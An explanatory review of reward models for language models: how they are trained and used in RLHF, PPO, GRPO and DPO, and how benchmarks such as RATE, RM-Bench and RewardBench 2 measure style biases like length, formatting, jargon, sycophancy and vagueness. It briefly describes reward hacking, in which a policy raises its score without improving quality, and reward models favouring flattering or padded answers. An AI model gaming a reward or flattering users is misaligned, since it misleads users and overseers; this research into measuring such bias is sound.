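# Style biases in reward models and their effect on rankings of language models and fine-tuning methods

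## What is a reward model, and where are its scores used?

A reward model is trained to score a language model's answers in place of human judges. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for answers people would like better. Developers use these scores to fine-tune language models and to compare them. The scores also depend on style, including an answer's length, its formatting, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with the user. If a reward model favors the wrong style, it can bias both the language models trained with it and the rankings based on its scores.

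Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One language model answers "Canberra". Another writes a long paragraph about the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, the federation of the colonies and the search for a compromise site, but never says which city is the capital. If a reward model gives the second answer a higher score, it has made a mistake, plausibly because the paragraph looks the way good answers usually look.

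### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference data rather than on a list of correct scores. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Labellers see a prompt with two answers and choose one, and each judgement becomes a set of three texts: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The labellers need not be people. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models in *REWARDBENCH 2* using two data collections, one of which held 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. A reward model is typically a copy of a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with a layer that outputs one number.

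The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. For example, if a reward model scores "Canberra" at 1.0 and the evasive paragraph at 3.0, it predicts that a labeller would pick the paragraph 88 times in 100.

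Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). If the labeller chose "Canberra", the loss is 0.31 when the model scores it one point above the rejected answer and 1.31 when it scores it one point below, so the correction is larger in the second case. The loss has no term for truth, length or layout, so the model can lower it by rewarding any property that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. If labellers tended to choose longer answers because those were more complete, a model that scores completeness and a model that scores word count may fit their choices about equally well.

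A reward model's predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. The web edition of the RLHF Book notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Scores for answers to different prompts are therefore not directly comparable, and a 4 for "Canberra" and a 1 for a poem about autumn do not establish that "Canberra" is the better answer. Raw scores from different reward models are also hard to compare because, as Malik and colleagues observe, their ranges can differ wildly.

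### The score in training

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Developers first fine-tune a base model on examples of questions with good answers. They then train a reward model on preference data, and finally they use reinforcement learning to shift the language model, now called the policy, toward answers that score well. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the narrow sense, and its usual objective is

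average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is the prompt and y the answer that the policy wrote. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty keeps the policy near text of the kind that the reward model can judge.

The optimal policy for this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β at 0.5, a one-point advantage multiplies an answer's odds by about 7. With β at 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in most of their runs, it multiplies them by nearly 500 million. At the optimum, a modest gap in score can therefore become a near-certainty in behaviour, though real training stops far short of that point. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving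 β, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers alike can still train different policies. Some researchers drop the penalty altogether. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets β to zero.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are two algorithms for maximising this objective. In PPO, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the finished text, and a second network, the critic, estimates what score to expect. The update makes the answer's tokens more likely if the score is above the estimate and less likely if it is below. A clipping rule limits how far one round of updates can usefully change any token's probability. GRPO has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt (16 in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026) and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers to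 the Australia question score 1, 1, 2 and 4, the average is 2, and the update makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely, however high or low the scores are overall. When every answer in the group correctly names Canberra, the update depends only on whatever else affected the scores.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. Because the method is simple, researchers often use it to test reward models. Malik and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from one policy and used each of 113 reward models to select one, producing 113 systems that differed only in the reward model. Developers also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers.

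DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on preference pairs without using a reward model during training. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. (A further term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the comparison of two answers.) Training then raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The pairs still need labels, and a reward model can provide them cheaply by scoring two answers from the policy and marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. If the reward model scored the evasive paragraph higher than "Canberra", it would wrongly mark the paragraph as chosen, and DPO would train on that label like any other.

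A reward model that works well in one of these roles can fail in another. In the best-of-16 experiment, Malik and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy on their benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the selected answers. When they used 17 reward models in PPO, most of the decent ones led to similar policies, and some of the highest scorers helped little when they were built from a different family of language models than the policy.

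### The score as a yardstick

The second use of a reward model is evaluation. Researchers give two language models the same prompts, score all the answers and report either each model's mean reward or a win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer outscores the other's. These two measures can rank the models differently. If model A beats model B by 0.2 on nine prompts and loses by 5 on the tenth, A has a win rate of 90% but a mean reward 0.32 lower than B's. A win rate doesn't reflect the size of each gap, so a small, consistent bias toward one model's style counts as much as a large difference in correctness.

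A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built on. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, then converted the scores to ranks within each prompt because the reward models used different ranges. Reward models built on a given family of language models ranked that family's answers somewhat higher than other reward models did.

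An LLM judge also evaluates answers, but it is a general language model that a researcher prompts to compare two answers or grade one, and it need not be trained on preference pairs to do so. Many public win rates come from judges that compare each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. A judge outputs a verdict in words or a coarse grade, whereas a reward model outputs a number on a continuous scale. When Malik and colleagues asked judges for grades from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several answers the same grade.

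Generative reward models have made the boundary less clear, because they learn from preference data but write an assessment before they score. The generative reward model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) receives two answers, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair.

### Where learned rewards remain in use

For mathematics and much of programming, developers can now do without a reward model. A short program compares the final answer with a reference or runs the code against tests, and the policy trains on the result. Requests for advice, summaries or letters have no reference answer. *RRC* (2026) says that reward models must supply the reward for such open-ended tasks because verifiable rules cannot.

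Yin and colleagues compared training with a reward model to training with an automatic checker, using copies of one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 5,000 prompts per copy. A copy trained on mathematics problems with the checker scored 79.8% on a standard mathematics test, and a copy trained on chat prompts with the reward model scored 79.2% without ever seeing a reference answer. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the mathematics-trained copy had a win rate of 29.9% and the chat-trained copy 61.2%. Part of that gap comes from the prompts, because replacing the checker with the reward model while keeping the mathematics problems added only 4.4 points. The comparison may also be partly circular, since an LLM judge decided the wins and may favor the same styles as the reward model. On a second chat benchmark, the chat-trained copy still led by 77.0 to 62.8 after a correction for length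 and markdown formatting. Those two features are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the correction doesn't cover tone or confidence.

Developers' accounts from 2026 show the same division of labour, and the learned reward models are increasingly generative. *Nemotron 3 Super* was trained in 21 environments under the heading of verifiable rewards, with a generative reward model used throughout, and then in a separate RLHF stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped conventional scalar reward models and has the policy itself generate the evaluations on hard-to-verify tasks, guided by written rubrics. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, and describes the generative kind as harder to exploit but noisier.

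Developers made this change partly in the hope that a scorer that reasons will be harder to exploit. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2026) cites several studies as finding that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving the quality the score was meant to measure. Yet *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) builds a length penalty into its generative scorer to stop answers from growing during training, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adjusts its rewards for length and adds a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality. Long outputs cost money, which may be part of the motive, but these developers evidently did not rely on the scorer alone to control length. Scalar models also remain common in research. Yin and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues, for example, both trained policies against the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

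### What counts as a style bias

A style bias is a difference in score between answers with the same content and correctness, caused by how they are written. For example, "Canberra" and "The capital city of Australia is **Canberra**." give the user the same fact, so if the second scores higher, the difference comes from its wording, length or bold type. The evasive paragraph is a poor test for style bias because it differs from "Canberra" in length, commitment and content. A high score for it would be an error, but wouldn't show which feature caused it. The paragraph is vague, meaning its claims are so broad that they commit to little. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" expresses uncertainty but still names the city, and a reward model may treat vagueness and uncertainty quite differently.

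A preference for length or structure is sometimes right. Instructions for changing a tyre are easier to follow as numbered steps, and Lambert argues in an appendix that people underrate how much style helps convey information. Longer answers also often have more substance, because explanations take words. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it makes no difference to an answer's expected true quality once the prompt and the answer's other features are known. By this test, extra words are spurious when the question is which city is Australia's capital, but they may well not be when the question is why Canberra was chosen, since a one-line reply would leave out most of the story. The test is hard to apply in practice because nobody observes true quality directly, and length can serve several purposes within a single answer.

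The size of a style bias also matters. Malik and colleagues built a set of questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checked whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeded the spread among the correct ones. Score differences due to style can be compared with that gap in the same way. Suppose that, for a question about Australia's capital, "Canberra" scores 3.0, a full sentence giving the same answer scores 3.4, and "Sydney" scores 0.5. The 0.4 points for phrasing will nudge a policy toward full sentences, which few users would mind. But if a fluent, well-formatted paragraph in favour of Sydney scores 3.6, style has raised a wrong answer above both correct ones.

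## How is a bias toward style measured, and do reward-model benchmarks catch it?

To measure a style bias, researchers have to separate the effect of style from everything else that affects a reward model's score. They can correlate scores with a stylistic feature across many answers, rewrite answers so that little except that feature changes, or write both correct and incorrect answers in several styles. These methods can give quite different results for the same reward model.

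### Correlating scores with a feature

The easiest method is to score a collection of answers with the reward model and correlate the scores with the answers' word counts. It needs no new text and works for any other feature that a program or a labeller can mark. It is less reliable when the answers respond to different prompts.

A reward model might give scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 to answers of 5, 10 and 15 words to the question about Australia's capital. It might give scores of 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8 to answers of 200, 210 and 220 words to the question of why Australia chose Canberra. Within each prompt, longer answers score lower, and the correlation between length and score is −1. Pooled over all six answers, the correlation is +0.99, mostly because of the gap between the two prompts, whose scores aren't comparable.

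A within-prompt correlation avoids this problem. The researcher subtracts each prompt's average score and average length from those of its individual answers, then correlates the differences. This correlation also matters for training with GRPO, because if the longer answers in a group tend to score higher, the update will favor longer answers, whatever the reason for their scores.

Even a correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt doesn't establish a bias, because longer answers are often more complete. A reward model that scored completeness perfectly and ignored word count would still produce a positive correlation with length. A researcher could compare only equally complete answers, but would then have to measure completeness and everything else that tends to accompany length.

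*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with film reviews. If the negative reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, the difference in average reward between the two groups includes the effect of the typos. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that sentiment has a large effect on a reward model that doesn't respond to it.

### Rewriting an answer twice

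A style bias is a causal effect. For a feature that is either present or absent, Reber and colleagues define that effect as the average of

r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without the feature)

where the two versions of y, alike in everything else, form a counterfactual pair. A dataset contains only one version of each answer, so a language model has to write the other. Rewriters don't follow the instruction to change nothing else, however. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever else the instruction asks for.

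RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) accounts for the traces that rewriting leaves in an answer by rewriting it twice. A language model first reverses the style feature, then rewrites the result to restore it. The researcher compares the two rewrites instead of using the original, because both should carry the same traces.

Reber and colleagues show the effect with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review, beginning "It wsa great to see smoe", scored −7.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some", it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored "It was great" without the typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two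 rewrites correctly shows no effect.

The algebra is short. Write the score as the feature's contribution plus g, the contribution of everything that the rewriter alters by accident. For an answer that starts out with the feature:

original − first rewrite = effect of the feature + g(original) − g(first rewrite)

second rewrite − first rewrite = effect of the feature + g(second rewrite) − g(first rewrite)

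In the second line, the g terms cancel on average if the rewriter's accidental changes follow the same pattern in both directions. The proof also requires those changes to add to the score independently of the feature. For example, a typo must lower the score as much in a positive review as in a negative one. The first condition is somewhat harder to meet for length, because a language model that lengthens an answer tends to add examples and qualifications, while one that shortens it has to drop some.

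In the typo experiment, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues raised the share of misspelled words, while the other two estimates moved further from zero. They ran a similar test on 9,374 reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and varying how often long reviews were positive. RATE's estimate of the effect of length stayed near zero whatever the mix of reviews. The true effect was about zero in both tests, so they are good evidence that RATE avoids detecting effects that aren't there, but weaker evidence that it measures the size of a real effect correctly.

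Reber and colleagues tested several high-ranking reward models on film reviews, long explanations and general assistant answers. Simple comparisons of averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. This conclusion applies to length with the content held fixed, which in practice means padding. It leaves open whether reward models overvalue the extra material that longer answers usually contain.

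Adding a feature to answers that lack it may change the score by a different amount than removing it from answers that have it, so RATE estimates the two effects separately and then averages them.

### A study of five features

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double rewrite to compare reward models with people. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated queries that expressed an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, reasoning that scientific questions call for specific answers.

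GPT-4o wrote an answer to each query, rewrote it to increase the feature, then rewrote it again to reduce the feature. The last two texts formed the pair: a perturbed answer with more of the feature and a base answer with less. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided. The judges were online workers for four of the features and the researchers themselves for vagueness. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public preference collection, scored the pairs too. (The study also covers three LLM judges.)

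Two measures summarise the comparison. Let Δs be the score of the perturbed answer minus the score of the base answer, let H be 1 if the human majority preferred the perturbed answer and 0 otherwise, and let 1[Δs > 0] be 1 if the reward model preferred it and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δs > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ | 1[Δs > 0] − H |

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the perturbed answer, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. If the reward model prefers the perturbed answer in 60 pairs out of 100 and the human majority prefers it in 30, their skews are 60% and 30%. Miscalibration is then at least 30%, and it is 90% if the two never prefer the perturbed answer in the same pair.

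The right comparison for a reward model's skew is the human skew, not 50%. On jargon, the reward models' skew was 47.5%, which looks neutral, but people preferred the jargon-heavy answer in only 20.9% of pairs. Miscalibration counts disagreements between reward models and people in both directions. It was 40.6% on sycophancy, although the reward models preferred the agreeable answer less often than people did. Comparing skews is therefore necessary to tell whether a reward model favors a feature too much.

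The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The rates were highest, above 50%, for vagueness and jargon. The skews of reward models and people differed by 20.5 percentage points on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much more of a feature one answer had than the other, for example by counting tokens, and correlated this difference with the preferences. The mean correlation was −0.12 for human labels, which slightly favored answers with less of a feature, and +0.36 for a reward model's labels, which more strongly favored answers with more of it.

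After the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits, only 85 to 98 pairs remained per feature. With 90 pairs, a rate of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the figure for any single feature is rough. The average over all five features is more precise because it uses about 460 pairs.

The human labels are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote by the three judges as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. For length the rate was 71.9%, which implies that only about one pair in six had a unanimous vote. Three coin tosses would all match one time in four, though these judges could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Even a reward model that matched average opinion on every pair would sometimes disagree with a majority of three judges, so part of the 39.4% is probably noise in the labels.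 This noise affects the skews less, because errors on individual pairs partly cancel in an overall rate.

The rewrites have flaws that the double rewrite can't fix. In the study's example for length, the base answer states in one line that regular exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging and cycling, a figure of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, and it weakens the claim to what people "may experience". So it has more content, jargon and expressed uncertainty as well as more words. The instruction for adding jargon doesn't require the rewriter to keep everything else the same, and the one for vagueness replaces specific claims with broad ones by design. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing list structure, presumably a copying error.

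Skew also depends on how much the rewriter changed. A reward model might barely respond to a 10% increase in length but respond strongly to a threefold one, so the skews for length and jargon aren't on a common scale. The comparison with people is more reliable because they judged the same pairs that the reward models scored.

### Crossing correctness with style

Counterfactual pairs can show that a reward model responds to style, but not whether style affects its scores enough to make it score a wrong answer above a correct one. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test this directly. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of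 quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct sentence.

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so that authorship wouldn't reveal which was better. An uncensored model wrote the harmful answers for the safety prompts. For chat, the researchers inserted factual errors into correct answers and had people check the result. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

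| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct: detailed with markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

"Hard" accuracy is the reward model's accuracy on comparisons where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. In the easy cells the correct answer is the more elaborate one, and in the normal cells the two answers match in style. Random guessing would score 50% in every cell. A reward model that looked only at style would score 100% on the easy cells and 0% on the hard ones, while one that ignored style would score the same on both. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore roughly measures how much style affects the model's choices.

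The table gives results for six of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, in per cent.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 69.0 |
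| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The benchmark's best-known figure, 46.6%, is the hard accuracy of the model with the highest average. That model usually recognised the correct answer when the styles matched, but did slightly worse than guessing when the incorrect answer looked better. Its hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The overall figure is higher because it includes safety, where refusals are easy to tell apart from harmful answers. Of the 20 models with the highest averages, 13 had a hard accuracy below 50%. SOLAR, by contrast, did better when the correct answer was the plainer one, so a high hard accuracy can reflect a bias toward plain answers rather than indifference to style.

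The average doesn't show these differences. The first two models in the table are 0.1 points apart overall, but their gaps between easy and hard accuracy are 42 and 31 points.

RM-Bench and RATE differ most clearly on FsfairX and OffsetBias, which both groups tested. Reber and colleagues found that simple comparisons exaggerated the effect of length on both models, and that OffsetBias, which was developed to correct biases in FsfairX, was a smaller improvement than it seemed. On RM-Bench, the gap between easy and hard accuracy is 43 points for FsfairX and 34 for OffsetBias. That improvement is also modest, but both gaps are large, probably because the styles in RM-Bench differ in more than padding. In chat, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, so the concise answers must leave out most of the material. Two of the three hard cells compare a concise answer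 with a full-length one. Low hard accuracy therefore means that length, detail and formatting together outweigh a factual error, which is a serious fault in a reward model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured five public reward models on the hard setting before trying to correct them. Their accuracy ranged from 44.6% to 60.0%, with a mean of 52.5%. This mean is higher than RM-Bench's 46.6% because the two papers average differently, so it doesn't show progress. RM-Bench weights its four domains equally, whereas *BiasReducer* weights them by size, which gives chat less than a tenth of the total. With equal weights, the mean falls to 46.0%. The five models' mean hard accuracy was 26% in chat, 32% in code, 41% in mathematics and 85% in safety.

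Only one of the five, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, belongs to a newer generation, and it scored highest, at 60.0% (54.9% with equal weights). On the chat prompts, it still preferred the incorrect answer in more than two-thirds of the hard comparisons. All five models are small (at most 8 billion parameters), so their results don't show how the strongest reward models of 2026 would do.

Liu, Miao and colleagues also assembled 1,000 pairs of unedited chatbot answers in which a person had preferred the answer that was shorter and no more heavily formatted. The newer Skywork model's preference matched the person's in only 22.9% of these pairs, the second-lowest result of the five models, although it had led on RM-Bench's hard setting. Agreement is low partly because of how the pairs were chosen. Human votes contain mistakes, and selecting votes that went against length and formatting also selects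 mistaken votes of that kind. But this affects all five models alike, so it doesn't explain why the two tests rank them so differently.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Most reward-model benchmarks aim to measure overall accuracy. The first widely used one was RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues published in 2024. It gives a reward model a prompt with a better and a worse answer and counts how often the model scores the better one higher. According to Liu, Yao and colleagues, the builders of such benchmarks often save effort by taking the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then score well by favouring the polished style of strong models, so a style bias can raise its accuracy. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models to rely less on the five features, the skews moved much closer to the human ones,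 but the average RewardBench score hardly changed.

Malik and colleagues changed several things in RewardBench 2. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which makes it less likely that developers have already tuned their models on them. Each prompt has four answers instead of two for most of the benchmark, so guessing gives 25% rather than 50%. The 1,865 prompts cover six areas:

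- factual accuracy, with some incorrect answers from models that had instructions to make subtle errors
- precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u"
- mathematics
- safety
- focus, where the incorrect answers respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt
- ties, the set of questions with many equally good answers

Existing reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on the second version of the benchmark than on the first. Scores on the two versions also agreed less closely for publicly released models than for those that Malik and colleagues trained themselves. They read this as a possible sign that outside developers had fitted their models to the first version.

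However, none of the six areas tests style. The answers come from 20 language models and from people, and they vary in length and layout but aren't deliberately paired. A style bias lowers a reward model's score when an incorrect answer happens to look better and raises it when the correct one does, and the final score doesn't separate the two effects. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which differ so much in RM-Bench's hard cells, score 73.9 and 73.1 on RewardBench 2, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have little reason to choose one over the other.

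### From benchmark score to trained policy

Developers usually want a reward model to train a policy, and a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) separately varied the preference data, the learning algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. Better preference data helped most, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Larger reward models improved mathematics by up to 5% and other areas only marginally. One of the researchers gives a similar account for a 13-billion-parameter model in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. Better data added 2.9 points and PPO another 1.2, after which a bigger reward model brought no reliable gain.

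In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 scores stopped predicting policy quality at roughly 50. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but most reward models that scored about 50 or higher on RewardBench 2 produced policies close to the DPO version, and those at 68.5 did no better than those at 49.8. A benchmark can apparently identify bad reward models for PPO without ranking the acceptable ones.

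Some of the high-scoring reward models that helped little were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT. These two models share a base model and differ only in their later fine-tuning, so even fairly closely related models can be a bad match. Reward models also did worse when their training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. The model mismatch had the larger effect, which persisted when Malik and colleagues lowered the penalty β from 0.05 to 0.0325. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model, rather than downloading the reward model itself.

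Benchmarks also include only a limited sample of the kinds of answers a reward model has to judge in training. Benchmark answers come from a fixed set of language models, whereas the policy keeps producing new answers and shifts toward whatever scores well. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues (2025) that training depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary among the policy's own answers to a prompt. Accuracy on other models' answers doesn't measure that variation.

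Liu, Yao and colleagues claim that accuracy on RM-Bench is more closely linked to policy performance than accuracy on RewardBench is. They compared the benchmark accuracy of four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with how well the four policies trained with them by PPO did on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). Both p-values are consistent with twelve data points, presumably four policies on three kinds of task, but results for the same policy aren't independent. They also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, which could have helped RM-Bench. The difference between the two correlations is therefore suggestive at best.

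They also evaluated the four policies on a chat benchmark with and without a correction for length and markdown formatting. The correction lowered scores less for policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat, which suggests that the reward models' bias toward style carried over to the policies. But there were only four reward models, each trained on a different dataset, so the pattern could easily have another cause.

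## Do reward models prefer long answers to correct short ones?

Older reward models often prefer long answers to correct short ones. Several recent models give a correct solution to a mathematics problem a lower score after a rewriter pads it, but some of these models still tend to score longer answers higher in ordinary chat.

### The older pattern

The usual view is that reward models favor longer answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces this bias to human raters, who find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model trained on their choices can learn the same bias.

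In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary reward models on 30,000 pairs from HH, a preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. The answer labeled as better was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs and the shorter one in 40%. Their 7-billion-parameter model gave that answer the higher score in 80.1% of the pairs where it was longer, but in only 58.7% of those where it was shorter. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had almost the same results, so the larger size didn't reduce the bias.

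These accuracies imply that the reward model picked the longer answer in about 64% of the pairs with unequal lengths, compared with 59% for the labels. If its overall accuracy of 71% had been the same whether the label favored the longer or the shorter answer, it would have picked the longer one in only 54% of pairs. The model therefore favored longer answers more than its training signal justified, but it still picked the shorter answer more than half the time when the label did.

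Zhao and colleagues also fitted a small network to predict the reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly for short answers, more slowly for medium ones and erratically for long ones. An extra sentence therefore tends to raise the score more in a short answer than in a long one.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found a stronger bias in a reward model they trained on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to questions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with answer length. They divided the data by how the chosen and rejected answers compared in length. The reward model was wrong on 19% of "length-sensitive" pairs, where people favored more detail, and on 64% of "length-neutral" pairs, where a direct answer was enough. An error rate of 64% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model often picked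 the longer answer because it was longer.

Neither experiment deliberately set a long wrong answer against a short correct one. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that did this with trivial calculations. GPT-4 systematically preferred the long answer, even when it was wrong and the short one was right. Because GPT-4 was an LLM judge standing in for a reward model, the result is only indirect evidence about trained reward models.

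### A test on school mathematics

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests for length bias on GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems, where extra words can't make a correct answer more correct. The researchers prepared three solutions to each problem. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general language model, attempt every problem 100 times, then sampled one correct and one incorrect attempt, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. For the third solution, they told the same model to rewrite the correct one at two to three times the length or more, explaining each step thoroughly and adding context while keeping the same answer. These verbose versions averaged 477 words.

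Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one, then with the verbose correct one. A reward model that responded only to correctness would pick the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

The oldest of the five reward models is a 2023 model from OpenAssistant, built on a small language model called DeBERTa. Three others belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training pipeline but have different base models. The fifth is one that Malik and colleagues trained for RewardBench 2. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution higher than the incorrect one.

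| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% in the second column mostly reflects a preference for longer text. The experiment had no verbose incorrect solutions. But since DeBERTa apparently couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems, it would presumably have preferred a long incorrect solution to a short correct one about as often.

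All four recent models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. The change was largest for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the incorrect solution 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% of the time when it was verbose. These models can prefer a shorter wrong solution to a longer correct one, which is the opposite of the usual worry about length.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the developers of the recent models, who curated their training data to remove a preference for verbosity and may have gone too far. The table is some evidence that training matters, since AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B are both built on Llama 3.1 8B but lost 25.0 and 7.5 points. However, the experiment doesn't compare the same reward model with and without the curation, so it can't establish the cause.

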